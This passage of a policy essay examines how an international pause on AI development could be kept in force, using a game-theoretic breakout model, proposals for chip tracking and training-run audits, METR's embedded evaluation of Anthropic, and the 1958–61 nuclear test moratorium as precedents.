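Others fear that a pause would become permanent, and they have a good example in whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and promised to review the decision by 1990. Ending the moratorium requires a three-quarters majority. The commission's scientists spent years developing a method for setting safe catches, and by 1993 they had unanimously recommended it. The commission still declined to put it into effect, and the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest.

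By then many members opposed whaling altogether, so evidence about safe catches couldn't satisfy them. The moratorium is still in force. Norway, which had formally objected to it, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

A pause on AI could go the same way. People who wanted the pause because AI might escape human control could come to value it for protecting jobs, and might then reject any proof that AI was safe. Governments would lose whatever AI could have contributed to medicine and economic growth, and nobody could easily measure the loss.

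However, a pause that looks permanent gives members a reason to leave, as Japan left the whaling moratorium. The moratorium survived because the other countries can still protect most whales when a few countries hunt them. An AI pause might not survive the departure of the United States or China, so it seems more likely to collapse too early than to last forever. The biologists' pause of 1974 ended within seven months because the people who had called it wanted to get back to work, and AI developers would be at least as eager to do so.

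The parties could guard against both failures by making a stop easy to start and harder to prolong. In the five-government example, any one government could call a 30-day halt. These halts would often be mistaken, but each mistake would delay the developers by only a month. Extending the halt for a year might take three votes, and each later extension might also require a published report from the inspectors on which safety conditions the developers had still not met. A government that wanted the pause to last for other reasons would then need two others willing to support that publicly. A government that called false alarms to slow its rivals would halt its own developers each time, and the rules could also limit how often each government may call a halt.

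## Keeping a stop in force

An agreement to stop can increase the reward for breaking it. While everyone is racing, a country that keeps developing AI mostly keeps its place. Once its rivals have stopped, the same work could put it ahead. A breakout is a secret or sudden return to development by a party that had agreed to stop. An agreement is unlikely to last unless the other parties can detect a breakout and respond to it in time.

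The response window is the time the others have to respond when one rival cheats. If a cheating rival would need 12 months to overtake you, and you would need two months to restart your own training, you have ten months to detect the cheating. If you detect it in the eleventh month, you will fall behind even if you restart at once.

### A game with inspectors

*Agreements Have a Clock*, in which Gan calculated how long a halted leader stays ahead, also contains a game about whether a joint pause can hold. One country leads and the other follows, but both have the same payoffs:

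| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **It advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. Each expects half of that control unless one develops AI while the other pauses, in which case the developer takes all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

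- Joint restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- An unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- Waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing is worth 0.4 more than pausing if the rival advances, and 0.7 more if the rival pauses.

Inspectors can make cheating less attractive. If they discover a breakout within the response window, the other country restarts and both end up in a race, which is worth 1.0 to each. The cheating country should expect this response, because the other country gets only 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

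Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time. Cheating is then worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* on average, which is no more than the 2.5 from complying if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If inspectors would make *m* discoveries a month on average, their chance of catching the cheat within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). So the monitoring deters cheating if

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

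With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors would still take 31 months on average to discover a secret program. They can be this slow because a cheat who is caught loses so much.

Both countries also have to accept the cost of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27*m* for each. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept a cost above 1.5, and *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring can both deter cheating and be worth its cost only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

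Monitoring that deters cheating would often fail to stop a country that cheated anyway. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters, such a country would succeed 68% of the time. At the highest level both countries would accept, it would still succeed about half the time at the start of the pause. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what each gains from the agreement. A government that trusts its estimate of the rival's payoffs might accept those odds, but one that thinks the rival is reckless probably wouldn't.

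### Why the window shrinks

In the example, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the less time it needs to overtake the other, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
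| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0. The value of the pause falls below that at month 18.9, when the window drops to 6.9 months. At month 24, better monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. This is the limit in the example because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and after that date a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond. It lasts only to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

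A country could shorten that delay by keeping a research team and a data center on standby, but its rival would see something that looks much like preparation for a breakout. Equal safety research on both sides is a less threatening way to gain time. In one version of Gan's example, this research raises the value of joint restraint from 2.5 to 2.6, and cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

### What makes a breakout decisive

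All these dates depend on the assumption that a follower wins the 3.2 as soon as it passes the point where the leader stopped. In Gan's own model of AI progress, passing that point doesn't guarantee a win. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but it then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6.

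If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout achieves little and the leader has much less to fear. The dates apply if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's computer networks. Analysts disagree about how much a small lead in AI is worth. The question matters even more between equals, because any secret progress puts the country that cheats ahead. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, two equal countries can't sustain an agreement at all if a six-month lead is decisive. They can sustain one for 12.4 months if a decisive lead is 12 months, and for 22.8 months if it is 18 months.

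The threat to restart is also less reliable than the example suggests. Gan's simulations of AI progress put the risk of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 80%, twice the figure in the game. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join such a race, so its threat isn't believable and no amount of monitoring helps. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. The belief that racing is very dangerous is therefore a reason to want a pause, but it also weakens the main punishment for cheating.

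Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real inspectors would, and a mistaken report could restart the race. The values and costs are invented too, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a sound basis for planning a treaty.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with the chips, because advanced chips are expensive and few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors would need permission, but no new technology, to visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

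Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data center could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it in a facility that both sides trust. The owner would have to account for enough chip-hours that the remainder could not support a forbidden training run. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and a forbidden run needs a million chip-hours. To rule out a run within one month, the owner must account for 86% of the center's capacity over that month. But a cheat could spread the run over a year, and ruling that out would require accounting for almost 99% of the year's capacity.

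Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might keep its fast internal links but have a very slow link to the outside. That link could carry answers to customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in an ordinary training run. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Slowing the links would be less effective against reinforcement learning, in which much of the computation is a model generating text, as it does for customers.

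*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes prohibiting training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and having inspectors approve and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At good efficiency, 16 such chips would need about two years to reach the higher limit, so one hidden cluster of that size wouldn't be much of a threat. But a hundred such clusters working together could reach it in about a week if they could exchange data efficiently enough.

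By December 2026, companies had tried some of these checks, but there was no public sign that rival governments had tried any on each other.

| Check | What it could establish | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Counting declared chips | How much computing power each side has | Export controls track some sales; no mutual counts |
| Inspecting data centers | Whether the declared chips are still there | Proposals only |
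| Auditing training runs | Whether any run exceeds a limit | Developers report large runs to the EU; no rival re-runs them |
| Testing models | What a finished model can do | Outside evaluators do this regularly, with companies' consent |
| Embedding evaluators | What a company is working on | Under way at Anthropic |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They were still fairly hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If two governments trusted each other enough to let inspectors live in their data centers, they could start without special chips. But rivals that want a joint pause because they distrust each other may be reluctant to allow this.

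### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators have progressed further than any other method. Amodei called them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had earlier piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews that the company provided.

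In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish what it finds. Anthropic can't veto a conclusion, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

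The first results came out on November 5, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the METR staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. If people with this much access can't measure a company's speed more precisely, an agreement to slow down by, say, 20% would be almost impossible to check. A complete stop to large training runs should be easier to recognise.

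METR also showed that it could publicly disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The reason is sensible, but the removal is a serious limitation, because those developers are the ones who would need convincing that Anthropic had stopped, and they would have to take METR's word for it.

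In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No". Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works from a building that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges wrote this before METR published its November findings, which suggest that METR is more willing to criticise Anthropic than Gyges feared. But Anthropic could still revoke METR's access on the day it decided to break a pause. The evaluators' sudden departure would at least serve as a warning if rivals had agreed to treat it as one.

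The independent auditors in the White House accord mainly assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Confirming that nobody is training a new system is a different job. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

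### When openness is dangerous

Governments have more to hide than companies do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help an enemy attack it. If inspections can't show compliance without putting a state in too much danger, two states will keep arming even when an agreement would leave both better off.

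In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons had to investigate the security services that were hiding evidence, which also protected Saddam Hussein. Newspapers reported in early 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq a few weeks earlier, targeting some of the same services. Saddam therefore had good reason to fear inspectors even where he had no weapons left to hide.

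AI inspections would create similar dangers. A visitor who can count the chips in a data center can also learn where its power and cooling systems are, which would help anyone planning to sabotage it. Repeating a training run could reveal the methods behind it. Even a chip that reports its own location arouses suspicion. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained security risks.

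Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not this danger, but the game shows how much the danger could matter. If accepting inspectors exposes each country to an extra expected loss of 0.5, each will spend at most 1.0 on the monitoring itself instead of 1.5, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 10.3. Cooperation would then end just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

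Inspectors can reduce the danger by reporting less. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the evidence, and an international body could announce that a data center had passed without saying how. On-chip location checks could reveal only a chip's approximate location. Scher and Thiergart also discuss attaching a tamper-proof processor to each chip, which could confirm that the chip was doing its declared work without revealing the details. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Each side would still have to trust that the processor had no hidden functions, even though the United States or its allies would probably have made many of the parts.

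### The test moratorium of 1958

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced the same problem when they discussed a nuclear test ban, and they stopped testing for almost three years without solving it.

On March 31, 1958, having just finished a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union became the first to announce that it would stop, though it would feel free to resume if the others continued. It gave up little, because it needed time to prepare another series anyway. The Americans were about to begin a series in the Pacific and went ahead with it. But public alarm about fallout was growing, and President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides first work out whether anyone could verify compliance with a ban.

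Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that a network of up to 170 land stations and about ten ships could identify most explosions, even underground ones, of five kilotons (a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb) or more. On August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would begin, provided the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. It had less need to test than before, since the United States had agreed in July to share information about weapon design.

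All three governments hurried to test before the deadline. The United States set off more than 30 explosions in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union also resumed testing and continued past the deadline, until November 3. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. None of the three then tested a bomb until September 1961.

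The governments never signed anything. Each made its own announcement and renewed it when it chose. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing, though it would give notice first. For the last 20 months of the pause, the Americans did not test, though they had made no promise to refrain.

### What they could and couldn't detect

American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 from its radioactive dust, and by 1958 both sides could routinely detect tests this way. A government that broke the moratorium by testing in the open air would have expected the whole world to know within days.

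Underground tests were harder to detect. The Nevada explosions of October 1958 produced weaker tremors than the Geneva experts had expected. In January 1959 the Americans announced that the proposed network could reliably identify underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. American physicists then calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge cavity could make its tremor up to 300 times weaker. For some tremors, inspectors would have to visit the site to tell whether the cause was an earthquake or a bomb. The United States and Britain asked for about 20 visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered three and called anything more a cover for spying.

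The Soviet complaint was partly an excuse, but it had some basis. Soviet leaders were hiding how few long-range missiles they had, and teams of foreigners travelling around the country might have found out. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Two weeks later, the summit collapsed where leaders had hoped to make progress on a test ban.

Historians have found no convincing evidence that any of the three secretly exploded a bomb during the moratorium. But from early 1960, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out dozens of experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapon tests, though that is disputed. A developer that has promised not to train new models could just as easily decide that its latest experiment doesn't count as training.

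### How the moratorium ended

France had never agreed to the halt in nuclear testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on February 13, 1960, and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that France, as an American ally, could be testing for the whole alliance, and warned that it might have to resume its own tests.

The French tests gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a justification for resuming testing, but they probably weren't his main reason. The Americans couldn't have learned much from four early French devices. The Soviet Union had carried out fewer than half as many tests as the United States, so the moratorium preserved an American advantage. Soviet weapon designers also had new warheads they wanted to try, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong in his confrontation with the West over Berlin.

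On July 10, 1961, Khrushchev told his leading weapon scientists that nuclear tests would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him. The Soviet government announced the decision on August 30 and resumed testing two days later, while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. It set off more than 50 bombs in just over two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons.

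The Americans answered with a small underground test on September 15. But they had let their preparations for large atmospheric tests lapse, and didn't begin a new series in the Pacific until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet tests resumed. In Gan's example, an eight-month delay would leave only four months of the 12-month window, so an agreement couldn't have started. The United States could respond slowly because the Soviet tests weren't decisive. It had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and no single new bomb could change that quickly.

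The moratorium lasted as long as it did because all three governments had just finished testing and none wanted the blame for bringing back fallout. It provided no good way to stop a government willing to accept that blame. More listening stations wouldn't have helped, because they detect explosions, and Khrushchev's scientists spent the summer preparing in secret without exploding anything.

### The ban that needed no inspectors

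After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on inspections to verify a ban on nuclear tests. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev would accept two or three. Neither would move further, so in July they banned only the tests that each could detect with its own instruments from outside the other's territory, and left out underground tests.

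The 1963 treaty lets a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice. In 1961, Khrushchev had given two days' notice before resuming tests. France and China refused to join and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. This time the Soviet Union didn't use their tests as a reason to resume its own, and none of the three original members has tested a bomb in the atmosphere since.

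A treaty limited to what outsiders can see might also be the easiest kind to sustain for AI. Satellites can photograph a large data center under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, so two rivals that refuse inspectors might still limit new construction. The images can't show what the chips inside are doing. Developers would continue to improve their methods, as the nuclear powers continued to test underground, and some could hide chips in smaller buildings. But slower growth in computing power would also keep the response window open longer, giving the two sides more time to agree on inspections.
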